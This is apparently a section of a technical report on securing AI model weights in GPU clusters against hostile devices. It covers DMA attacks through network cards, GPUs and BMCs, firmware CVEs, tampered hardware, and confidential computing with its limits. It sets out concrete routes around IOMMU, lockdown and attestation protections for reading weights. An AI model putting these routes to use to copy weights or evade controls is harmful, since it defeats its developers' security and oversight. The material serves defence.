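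A memory window tied to the new server's queue pair would be safer, if the drivers support windows on GPU memory. The monitoring service could not use the window's key even if it guessed it, and the running server could close the window as soon as the transfer ended. Opening and closing windows takes some work, but *OneSidedMW* (Wang, Gu and colleagues) has the network card do this work instead of the processor.

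The running server could also avoid remote reads by writing the weights into a buffer on the new server. It could then register its own region without remote access, so no rkey would let another machine read it. Taranov and colleagues recommend the same approach for storage servers, which never need clients to read their memory directly. The new server would have to accept remote writes during the transfer, so it should check the weights against a known hash before using them. A network card with altered firmware could bypass all of these restrictions.

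## How would an attacker come to control a device in a cluster?

An attacker with root on a server can misuse its devices without altering them, because the kernel gives each device the addresses it uses and root can change the kernel. Without root, an attacker could exploit a flaw in a device's firmware, or tamper with the device before the operator or the current tenant receives it. Researchers have demonstrated most of these routes, but only a few have appeared in real attacks.

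### Root and an unaltered device

DMA is most useful to root when a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, hides memory from the operating system. In Xen, one privileged virtual machine runs the device drivers, but even its administrator has no supported way to change Xen's code while Xen is running.

*Subverting the Xen hypervisor* (Wojtczuk, 2008) describes changing Xen's code using an ordinary network card. Software with root access put the card into loopback mode, in which it delivers outgoing packets back to itself. The card could then copy data between an ordinary buffer and any physical address, including Xen's memory. The host lost some real packets in the meantime, but packet loss is normal on networks. The method worked with every card that one common Linux driver supported.

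Wojtczuk did the same with disk controllers by making the kernel replace a buffer's physical address with another. Saving a file then wrote hidden memory to the disk. This took about 200 lines of code and worked with any make of controller. Most chipsets at the time had no IOMMU to prevent it.

An IOMMU stops this attack only if root cannot change its tables. Saleh (2025), in *KVM*, explains that in pKVM, an Arm hypervisor that protects virtual machines from the host's own kernel, the host could still use a GPU to access a protected machine's memory. Saleh's patches give the hypervisor control of the IOMMU. In the July version, Saleh (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/24] KVM*, the hypervisor intercepts the host's commands to the IOMMU, checks them, and adds a second stage of translation that the host cannot change. It also hides ATS from the host.

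This protection is not ready for most AI servers. According to the accompanying documentation, *[PATCH v7 24/24] KVM*, it covers only devices behind version 3 of Arm's SMMU. It does not yet support ACPI, which most servers use. Saleh tested it on a small Lenovo desktop and in QEMU.

Root can also use a device to hide an attack. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, assumed that an attacker could load a kernel module briefly and then had only an ordinary user's access. They demonstrated two attacks with NVIDIA GPUs:

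- The module altered NVIDIA's driver so that an ordinary user's GPU program could later map any page of host memory.
- The module loaded altered code into one of the GPU's small built-in processors, which handle jobs such as power management. That processor could then read and write all of host memory.

Both attacks worked with the IOMMU off or in pass-through mode. For strict mode, the researchers added an entry to the I/O page tables, had the GPU use it, and then erased it. The translation stayed in the IOTLB because strict mode clears only the entries that the kernel unmaps. The translation lasted more than a day on a nearly idle machine. It lasted a minute with a 2-megabit video stream running, or at least an hour if the GPU kept using it. Faster streams defeated the attack.

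Delayed invalidation stopped this trick by regularly clearing the whole cache, but the attacker could switch the kernel to strict mode by changing one variable. In a GPU cluster, heavy network traffic would probably push the translation out quickly. If the cluster uses pass-through mode, however, the attacker does not need the trick. Kernel lockdown, which limits how root can change a running Linux kernel, would make both attacks harder to start.

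Zhu and colleagues also tested PixelVault, a design that kept encryption keys in a GPU's registers to protect them from root. They used NVIDIA's debugger to read the key from a running GPU program that imitated the design. Weights in ordinary GPU memory are probably no safer from root unless the GPU is in a confidential computing mode.

An attack of this kind has been used against real targets, though on phones. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) analysed spyware that infected iPhones through iMessage. After the spyware gained access to kernel memory, a separate hardware protection still guarded the page tables. The spyware bypassed this protection by writing to undocumented registers of the GPU's coprocessor, which made the hardware write to a chosen physical address by DMA. Apple's firmware did not use these registers, and the researchers could not explain how the attackers knew about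 them. Apple fixed the flaw by stopping software from mapping the registers.

### Flaws in a card's firmware

A cloud customer in a virtual machine does not have root on the host but may control a virtual function of the host's network card. On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the command interface of its ConnectX cards and BlueField cards (data processing units, or DPUs). According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a user with a virtual function could write past the end of a buffer and possibly run code on the card. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same words.

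Code running inside the card might escape the IOMMU's limits on the virtual function by sending requests under the host's requester ID. If the host were in pass-through mode, those requests could reach all of its memory, including that of other customers' virtual machines. This escape is an inference, because NVIDIA describes only running code on the card. However, NVIDIA did rate the flaw as one that could affect more than the card itself, according to the copy of its record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026).

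Later that month, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the BlueField-3's Virtio-Net software, which presents virtual network cards to the host. An attacker could write chosen data to a chosen memory location and possibly run code, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026). This flaw was also rated 9.0. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches to 28 July.

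An earlier flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), was rated only 6.7 because an attacker needs high privileges to exploit it. It could still be useful to someone who rents a whole server and has root on it, since code they put on the card might remain after the rental ends.

Operators who get card firmware from their server's maker may have to wait for fixes. NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23299 on 22 October 2025. Dell's advisory for ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards in its servers, *DSA-2026-121* (2026), first appeared 132 days later, on 3 March. The delay may have helped with another flaw, CVE-2025-23351, which NVIDIA published in July. Dell's fixed firmware has a higher version number than the release that fixed that flaw, so servers with the March update were probably already protected.

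There is no public sign that attackers have used these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported no attacks using another group of flaws in BlueField, ConnectX and NVIDIA's AI servers. However, few operators can inspect the code running inside a network card, so an attack could easily go unnoticed.

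GPUs have firmware too, but an attacker may not need to alter it, since Lin and colleagues used an ordinary user's program to take control of a GPU's memory.

#### Attacks from the network

An attacker can sometimes take over a network card remotely, without an account on the server. In 2010, researchers at ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, did this to a Broadcom NetXtreme card by sending it packets that exploited a flaw in its remote-management feature. They then used the card's DMA to install a backdoor in the host's operating system. The attack worked only if an administrator had turned on remote management. In 2017, Google's Project Zero took over a phone's Wi-Fi chip by radio, then used the chip to attack the phone's main processor. Both were research demonstrations on hardware very different from the network cards in a modern cluster.

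### Management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, watch its console and update its firmware. It has its own processor and usually its own network connection, and it keeps running when the server is switched off.

CVE-2019-6260, which Stewart Smith of IBM disclosed in January 2019, affected the AST2400 and AST2500, two widely used BMC chips from ASPEED. On many servers, software on the host could read and write the BMC's memory without a password, through hardware connections that had been left open. An attacker with root on the host could therefore take over the BMC and keep control of it after the operator reinstalled the operating system.

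The BMC can also reach the host's memory, because ASPEED's chips have a DMA engine that copies data between the two over PCIe. If the IOMMU is in pass-through mode, an attacker who controls the BMC could use this engine to read weights in host memory and send them out through the management network. A BMC's network port often runs at only 1 gigabit a second, but 40 gigabytes would still take less than six minutes to send. The 2019 disclosure concerned access from the host to the BMC, so it does not show anyone stealing data this way.

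Attackers have compromised BMCs. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while appearing to install them. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw on the list. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass the login of MegaRAC, BMC software from AMI that many server makers use. Neither case is known to have involved reading host memory by DMA.

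A DPU can add another BMC to the server. In 2024 TZCERT, Tanzania's computer emergency response team, passed on NVIDIA's warning that a flaw in the BMCs on BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards might let an attacker take control of the system. Operators have to update these BMCs as well as the server's own BMC.

### Firmware from an earlier tenant

A customer who rents a whole server often has root on it and may be able to change the firmware of its BMC, network cards and drives. Erasing the disks does not remove those changes, so the next customer could receive a server with devices that run malicious firmware.

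In 2018, the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether changes to a server's BMC firmware would persist between customers on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. It published the results in 2019. Its researchers rented a server, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC firmware and added a BMC user account. They returned the server and later rented the same one again, recognising it by its serial number. IBM had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling BMC firmware before giving a server to another customer, even if the existing version appeared to be current.

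The experiment shows that a provider can clean up a server's accounts but miss changes to its firmware. It did not involve a GPU server or an altered network card, and Eclypsium did not report finding anyone else's malicious firmware. GPU servers have many more devices to check, including several network cards and sometimes DPUs.

### The supply chain and inserted cards

An attacker can also alter a device before it reaches the data centre, or tamper with a supplier's firmware update, which could compromise the same model of card across a whole cluster.

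Intelligence agencies have used methods like these. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment in transit to customers to install implants. In 2015 Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands, so that its malware survived when a drive was erased. Neither source describes an altered device using DMA to copy secrets from a server, but both show that capable attackers are willing to tamper with hardware or firmware.

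Someone with physical access to a server can install a hostile card. The board that Dumitru and colleagues used is based on PCILeech, an open-source project for reading and writing memory over PCIe. One side of the board plugs into the target and the other connects to the attacker's computer, which sends the commands, so the target needs no malicious software. The board's four PCIe lanes each run at 5 gigabits a second, which allows at most 2 gigabytes a second after encoding overhead, so copying 80 gigabytes of weights would take at least 40 seconds.

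People already use such boards outside research, mainly to cheat in online games by reading the game's memory from a second computer. Some games now require the IOMMU to be on. In December 2025, Riot Games disclosed that firmware on some ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI motherboards reported early DMA protection as active without properly starting the IOMMU. These were consumer motherboards, but the flaw gives data-centre operators a reason to test this protection rather than rely on a firmware setting.

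An attacker would find it harder to add a card to a server in a guarded data centre. They would usually have to shut the server down, which operators might notice, and then wait for it to reload the weights. A maintenance worker who replaces a faulty network card with an altered one would attract less attention.

### Signed firmware and roots of trust

Device makers can sign their firmware so that a card rejects updates from anyone else. This stops an attacker with root from installing a modified version, but an attacker with physical access might rewrite the card's flash memory directly. Secure boot detects such a change by checking the signature every time the card starts. The first code to run has to be in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, because altered code could skip the check.

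A card should also reject old versions of its firmware, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine release with a known flaw and exploit it. Even with this protection, signature checks can fail. In 2025 the security company Binarly found ways to bypass the signature checks on some Supermicro BMCs and install malicious firmware, including a way around a fix for an earlier flaw.

Caliptra is an open design for a hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that other security checks depend on. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 for processors, GPUs, network cards and other data-centre chips. When a chip starts, Caliptra checks its own firmware, records a cryptographic fingerprint of the chip's startup code, and can sign this record with a key unique to the device. The host can request the record through a protocol such as SPDM and compare it with the fingerprints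 of code versions the operator has approved.

None of this protects a card from a flaw in approved firmware. An attacker who exploited CVE-2025-23351 might run code in the card's working memory without changing the firmware in flash, so the fingerprint taken at start-up would still look correct. Restarting the card would remove that code, but the attacker could use the same flaw again until the operator installed the fix.

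Reinstalling a device's firmware between tenants can remove changes left by an earlier customer, provided the process does not rely on the old firmware. An ordinary update would not have removed the malware that Amnpardaz found, because the malware only simulated installing the new version. A safer process writes to the flash memory from outside the device, or starts the device in a recovery mode that runs from fixed code, and then compares the installed firmware with a known good copy.

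| Defence | Root misdirecting an unaltered device | Altered firmware in flash | Code injected through a flaw in signed firmware | Purpose-built hostile card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | No protection | Blocks it through the normal update route | No protection | No protection |
| Secure boot on the device | No protection | Rejects it at start-up | Removes it at a restart, but the flaw remains | No protection |
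| Root of trust with signed records | No protection | Reveals it to the host | Usually misses it | Exposes it if the host requires a valid identity |
| Reflashing between tenants | No protection | Removes it if the old firmware is not in charge | Removes it if the device also restarts | No protection |

No entry in the table stops root from misdirecting an unaltered device, because the device is correctly running its approved firmware. Preventing this requires something outside root's control to set the IOMMU's limits, as in pKVM.

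### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, covers hardware and suppliers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It describes five security levels, each meant to resist a more capable attacker. The measures that would limit control of devices begin mainly at level 3:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Measures for hardware and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Choose hardware with security in mind, monitor the supply chain, and routinely search the premises for unauthorised devices |
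| 4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Audit the source code of all hardware used on devices, validate it as secure, and ban other devices near the stored weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Inspect devices rigorously, formally verify key hardware, and buy only from extremely reliable sources or develop hardware internally |

RAND's wider list of physical threats includes both electronic waste and portable devices planted near sensitive systems, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Operators therefore have to protect hardware after they retire it as well as before they install it.

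Most AI companies would find it difficult to carry out the level 4 source-code audit alone, because a GPU server contains firmware from several suppliers and much of it is not public. An operator would need the suppliers' cooperation, and would also have to confirm that the firmware on each card was built from the code the auditors had read.

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now reach it with proven technology in data centres that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes (links that carry data in only one direction), and relies on mathematical proofs for its most important components. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency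 response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND still calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim of feasibility does not yet rest on a working example.

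## How far do confidential computing and protected PCIe links close these paths?

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine's memory even from root on the host, so a hostile host can no longer use a device to read that memory. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, it also disables GPUDirect RDMA, which clusters need for fast transfers between servers.

### Private memory on AMD and Intel processors

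A confidential virtual machine has private and shared memory pages. The processor encrypts the private pages with a key the host cannot obtain. The host and its devices can use the shared pages, so the virtual machine should keep plaintext weights only in private pages.

AMD's version, SEV-SNP, is meant to stop a malicious hypervisor that can read and write all host memory, choose which physical pages a virtual machine gets, and control its devices (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). On an ordinary server, this hypervisor could add the virtual machine's pages to a network card's I/O page tables and have the card read the weights.

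SEV-SNP adds a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each physical page. The IOMMU checks this table after it has translated an address. Suppose a virtual machine keeps weights in physical page e670. The hypervisor maps IOVA ff528000 to that page and orders a network card to overwrite it:

1. The IOMMU translates ff528000 to e670000. The hypervisor wrote the I/O page tables, so they permit the write.
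2. The IOMMU looks up page e670 in the Reverse Map Table and finds that it is private to the virtual machine.
3. The IOMMU rejects the write.

Encryption also protects the page against reads. The card's requests cannot use the virtual machine's key, so even a read that reached memory would return only encrypted data. This limits the damage from ATS too, because a card that sends a forged physical address still cannot use the key.

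The hypervisor can take a page back from the virtual machine, but the contents stay encrypted. If the hypervisor substitutes another page or restores old data, the virtual machine gets a fault it can detect.

Intel's equivalent, TDX, relies more on the keys themselves. The hardware manages them and the host cannot reach them (*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, 2026). According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), both designs let a device reach only shared pages that the IOMMU also allows.

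Pass-through mode is much less dangerous to a confidential virtual machine, since a card that can address all of physical memory still cannot read the private pages. But the protection ends when data leaves those pages, so the virtual machine's software has to encrypt weights before writing them to a disk or sending them over a network.

### Encrypted buffers for the GPU

The rule that blocks a hostile card also blocks the virtual machine's own GPU. NVIDIA's solution is to pass data through bounce buffers in shared memory:

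1. When the GPU driver starts inside the virtual machine, it agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware.
2. The driver encrypts a block of weights and places it in a shared buffer.
3. The GPU's DMA engine reads the encrypted block.
4. The GPU checks that nobody has altered the block, then decrypts it into its own protected memory.

Both ends count the blocks, so the GPU rejects an old block if an attacker sends it again. Unlike Linux's ordinary bounce buffers, these bounce buffers are accessible to the host and every device, so their protection depends entirely on encryption.

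The GPU also restricts other routes to its data. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, which should stop a neighbouring device from reading plaintext weights through the GPU's BAR. The server's management controller can read only basic health information. NVIDIA also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

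Confidential mode does not support splitting a GPU into partitions (MIG), according to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025). Each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine, so a malicious program would have to run in the same virtual machine as the model to attempt an attack like GPUBreach.

The host turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in one of the GPU's registers. A hostile host could leave it off, so before loading any weights, the virtual machine has to request a signed report of the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, a process called attestation. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation succeeds.

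The GPU also has a development mode that re-enables the performance counters. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that a GPU in this mode starts up already marked as ready. The attestation check correctly fails, but a user who skips it might not notice that the GPU is in development mode.

### The cost in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance of these protections on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each job with and without confidential computing, using the same hardware and disks.

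| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Text generation on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Text generation on one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Text generation on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Text generation on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Text generation on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% longer per step |
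| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% longer per step |

The GPU's calculations ran at almost full speed. Most of the delay on a single GPU came from sending it commands, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer. One test program sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds and cut output by a third.

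Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands and sending it as one. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, doing so reduced the slowdown from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

The standard software in the table was delayed for a different reason. It normally copies each new piece of text back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the delay by moving the copying to a separate thread.

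Jobs on several GPUs also have to encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies by 11 to 18 per cent, and small writes took about four times as long. Encryption slows training more than text generation because the GPUs exchange more data during training, and software changes cannot remove this slowdown.

Confidential computing slows large copies between the processor and a GPU the most. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes a second because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Using 16 threads slowed copies to the GPU to 5.4 gigabytes a second. Without confidential computing, the rate was 51.6. At 10 gigabytes a second, loading 80 gigabytes of weights would take about 8 seconds, compared with 1.6 without confidential computing. Another comparison in the paper gives an encrypted rate of 3.5 gigabytes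 a second, at which loading the same weights would take about 23 seconds.

This delay matters little for a server that loads a model once and runs it for days. NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdown in its text-generation tests. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject confidential computing for running a model on one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, where the slowdown is likely to be much greater.

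### GPUDirect RDMA and NVLink

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, and its later operations guide lists the feature as unsupported. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that GPUDirect RDMA was still blocked on the B200.

Data for another server therefore has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to the other processor, and then to the other GPU, passing through the encrypted buffers at each end. At 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) a second, one GPU could use only a fifth of the bandwidth of a 400-gigabit network card. That rate is close to the 85 gigabits a second that Yan measured when ACS sent ordinary GPU traffic through the root complex. The real rate could be lower, because the virtual machine also has to encrypt the data for the network.

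Blocking GPUDirect RDMA closes one of the easiest routes to the weights, since a network card with altered firmware can no longer read them from the GPU. But a company that trains a model across thousands of servers would probably not accept the loss of speed.

NVLink support depends on the generation of GPU:

| Generation | Traffic with the processor | NVLink traffic | GPUDirect RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
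| Hopper | Encrypted buffers | Unencrypted, in a mode that gives all eight GPUs to one virtual machine | Unsupported |
| Blackwell | Encrypted buffers | Encrypted between up to eight GPUs in a server | Unsupported |
| Rubin | NVIDIA advertises trusted device I/O | NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack | Not established |

On Hopper, someone who tapped the NVLink connections inside the server could read the data on them. Blackwell prevents this. NVIDIA's August 2025 software allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were using eight.

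NVLink can also join GPUs in different servers within a rack. NVIDIA calls the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of Rubin GPUs and Vera processors, its first rack-scale platform with confidential computing. This implies that the earlier GB200 and GB300 racks do not offer it across the whole rack. Traffic between racks normally uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, so protected NVLink does not replace GPUDirect RDMA there. The programme for CC Summit (2026), a June conference, lists an NVIDIA talk on a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing, but the description does not cover how data would travel between the nodes.

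### Direct access to private memory

A newer approach lets a device prove its identity and then use private memory directly, without bounce buffers. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO and Intel calls its version TDX Connect. Both combine three standards, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes:

- SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) authenticates the device and sets up a secure channel to it.
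- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe packets and detects changes to them.
- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine.

Trusted software or firmware on the processor's side works with a security manager inside the device. The host passes messages between them but does not learn their keys. A virtual machine gains a device as follows:

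1. **Authentication.** The device uses SPDM to present a certificate and signed measurements of its firmware.
2. **Link encryption.** The two sides agree on keys and turn on IDE.
3. **Locking.** The host assigns the device, or one of its virtual functions, to the virtual machine. TDISP locks the settings that affect security, and the device leaves its trusted state if the host changes them.
4. **Acceptance.** The virtual machine compares the firmware measurements with approved values and checks the locked settings. It can refuse the device.
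5. **Direct access.** The device marks its requests with a "T-bit", which identifies them as trusted. The processor then lets them reach that virtual machine's private memory.

The T-bit is harder to forge than the ATS mark that Thunderclap's board abused. It is valid only in a packet protected by the link's keys, so a different card cannot simply add it to its own requests, but the accepted device can still misuse it.

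IDE protects packets from someone who taps or alters the link, but with IDE alone, a hostile host could still change the device's settings or assign it to another virtual machine. TDISP prevents the host from doing either unnoticed.

All the hardware on the route has to support the protection. The processor and the GPU both need TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them has to carry IDE traffic. For GPUDirect RDMA, the network card needs TDISP as well. Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect could then work inside the protected boundary, but they present this as a future direction and did not test it.

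#### What is available

NVIDIA's documents are unclear about when TDISP will be usable. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes it in one place as an option for Blackwell with a compatible processor and software, and in another as a future feature. Asad and Grunseid found that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 and TDX system in June 2026.

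Linux support arrived in stages. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes required Linux 6.11 or later for AMD hosts, but a vendor's modified kernel for Intel hosts. The mainline kernel had by then gained basic TDX host support, in version 6.16. Version 6.19 added common code for authenticating devices and setting up IDE, with a first driver for SEV-TIO, but did not yet complete the TDISP steps that give a virtual machine direct use of a device.

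| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Private memory under SEV-SNP and TDX | Shipping, with host support in mainline Linux |
| NVIDIA's encrypted bounce buffers | Shipping for Hopper and Blackwell |
| Encrypted NVLink inside a server | Shipping for Blackwell |
| Device authentication and IDE set-up | In mainline Linux from 6.19, first for AMD |
| Direct GPU access to private memory through TDISP | Specified, but not shipping for the B200 and TDX system tested in June 2026 |
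| GPUDirect RDMA between TDISP devices | Possible under the standards, but not demonstrated on NVIDIA's GPUs |

Rubin may change the last two rows. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as supporting confidential computing, and NVIDIA says the GPU has "TEE-I/O", its name for trusted device I/O. An operator planning a cluster would still need to confirm that the protection covers the network cards as well as the GPUs.

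### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

On 9 December 2025, security organisations disclosed three flaws in the IDE standard itself. Four Intel employees had found them, The Hacker News (2025) reported. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) explains that each could make a receiver accept old or incorrect data:

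- **CVE-2025-9612:** An attacker may be able to change the order of encrypted packets without the receiver noticing. A device could then read an old value after software had replaced it.
- **CVE-2025-9613:** Every read request has a tag that matches it to its reply. If a reply is so late that the device gives up and reuses the tag, the device may accept the wrong data as the answer to a new request.
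- **CVE-2025-9614:** When a device moves from one virtual machine to another, a delayed write from the first may take effect in the second. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025) warns that this could expose data as well as corrupt it.

None of these flaws reveals the encryption keys. To exploit them, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe link and has to delay or insert packets at the right moment. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the severity of the first flaw at 1.8 out of 10, while INCIBE lists the third at 6.5.

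AMD's score is low partly because an attacker needs high privileges. That is reasonable for an ordinary server, where someone with those privileges can usually read the weights anyway. But confidential computing assumes that the host may be hostile, so the attacker may already have them. The score is therefore too low for a customer who relies on IDE.

The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. An unaffected GPU may still be connected to an affected processor, so an operator has to check both ends of the link.

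PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, responded with a correction to version 6.0 and a draft change to the standard. It plans to include the change in versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 hardware. Operators need firmware updates from their suppliers, because an operating system may be unable to detect these errors.

The effect on GPU servers was probably small in 2025 because NVIDIA's encrypted buffers do not depend on IDE. It will grow as operators replace the buffers with TDISP.

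### The risk from an accepted device

Attestation does not protect a virtual machine from flaws in approved firmware. If an attacker uses a flaw like CVE-2025-23351 to take over a network card that the virtual machine has accepted, the card still has its keys, and its requests still carry a valid T-bit.

TDISP can make this attack worse than it would be with bounce buffers. A compromised network card outside the trust boundary can read only shared pages, which should hold encrypted data. Once the virtual machine accepts the card, the card may be able to read private memory too. In TDX Connect, the device has to join the trusted computing base, the set of components the virtual machine relies on for its security. An operator who wants to protect weights from network cards may therefore prefer to accept only the GPU and keep the slower bounce buffers for network traffic.

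Doku, Laughton and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAPIO* that SEV-TIO assigns a device to a virtual machine rather than to one program. SEV-TIO therefore does not protect a model's weights from a monitoring tool running in the same virtual machine. If GPUDirect RDMA is supported again in confidential mode, the network card will also have to enforce rkeys correctly for remote machines.

Drivers inside the virtual machine can still have flaws like those that GPUBreach exploited. Encryption stops the host from forging the GPU's protected messages, but a compromised GPU can still send harmful ones. The host can also imitate a disk or network card and send arbitrary data to the virtual machine's drivers. A driver flaw could let the attacker run code inside the virtual machine, where the weights are available in plaintext.

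An attacker with physical access can also interfere with memory modules or their connections. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead cite three such attacks on current confidential computing designs: TEE.Fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM. BadRAM made two addresses lead to the same memory, and AMD's firmware now checks for this at start-up. However, SEV-SNP still does not aim to resist invasive physical attacks, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated ones from its threat model. Customers who do not trust a cloud provider's software therefore still have to trust its physical security.

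Confidential computing also depends on the processor maker's keys staying secret. Researchers have combined firmware flaws to extract the secret behind attestation reports on first-generation SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret can forge a report and could use it to persuade a customer to send model weights to a machine that does not protect them.

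## What can an operator enforce today, and how can it be checked?

An operator can already confine network cards to the memory their drivers map, if the cards don't need fast access to GPU memory. Most training nodes need that access, so their operators have to rely more on the cards' firmware and on limits outside the server. On either kind of server, root can get at the weights unless they are in a confidential virtual machine.

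### Five common set-ups

The table applies to a GPU server with weights in use. The remote peer is a machine with an RDMA connection to an unaltered network card.

| Set-up | Hostile network card | Root on the host | Remote peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal, IOMMU off | All host memory, and GPU memory exposed in a BAR | All host and GPU memory | Registered memory, if it has or can predict the rkey |
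| Bare metal, pass-through, ACS redirect off | The same | The same | The same |
| Bare metal, translation, ACS redirect on, ATS off | Pages mapped for the card, including unrelated data on them | All host and GPU memory, because root controls the IOMMU | The same |
| Virtual machine, translation, ATS on | All host memory, including other virtual machines', and exposed GPU memory | The virtual machine's memory and its GPUs | Memory that the virtual machine registered |
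| Confidential virtual machine with trusted I/O | Shared pages only, or private memory too if the virtual machine has accepted the card | Shared pages, and private pages in encrypted form | Registered memory, if the accepted card supports RDMA |

The last column barely changes because the IOMMU has no access to rkeys. A remote peer that exploits a flaw in the card's firmware can reach whatever a hostile card could.

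The third set-up is the strictest for an ordinary server, but it requires ATS to be off. The boot option `pci=noats` turns ATS off for every type of IOMMU, as Brucker, in *[PATCH v2 11/11] Documentation*, points out. In the kernel code that Sagar changed in *Commit 47c8846a*, the same option turns on translation blocking at PCIe ports that support it, which also protects GPUs below the same switch.

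The fifth set-up is not yet fully available for GPUs, so for now an operator has to use NVIDIA's encrypted bounce buffers instead.

### Kernel lockdown

Root can undo many of these settings while a server is running. Kernel lockdown, added in Linux 5.4, removes some of that power. According to its manual page, *kernel_lockdown(7)*, a locked-down kernel blocks unsigned kernel modules and direct access to kernel memory and PCI BARs. Lockdown starts automatically on machines that boot with UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of the software that starts the operating system.

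DMA was one reason for these limits. Garrett's *PCI: Lock down BAR access when the kernel is locked down* (2019) argued that an attacker could otherwise use a device to modify kernel code. The patch also stops programs, even those running as root, from writing to a device's PCI configuration registers.

Those registers include the ACS controls, so NVIDIA's and AMD's scripts for changing ACS on a running server should fail under lockdown. The operator has to use a boot option such as `config_acs` instead. This is also safer, because root can't change the controls with the same tools.

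Lockdown does not prevent changes to the IOMMU's mode. The Linux kernel's *sysfs kernel iommu groups* explains that a privileged user can detach a device from its driver and then change its group's type by writing to a file. The lockdown manual does not list this among the actions that lockdown blocks. Root could therefore move a network card to the `identity` type, which the kernel's documentation describes as "Maximum performance but zero protection".

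Lockdown also protects the kernel rather than the programs running on it, so root can normally still attach a debugger to the program that runs a model and read the weights. Here, lockdown mainly makes it harder for root to use a device to attack the kernel or a hypervisor.

In 2022, Oracle engineers found that an attacker could easily bypass Linux's lockdown feature on machines without Secure Boot by using a logging option in another security feature. Phoronix's *Linux Lands Fix For A Trivial Lockdown Bypass Bug* reported that the flaw had been in Linux since 2019.

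### VFIO's no-IOMMU mode

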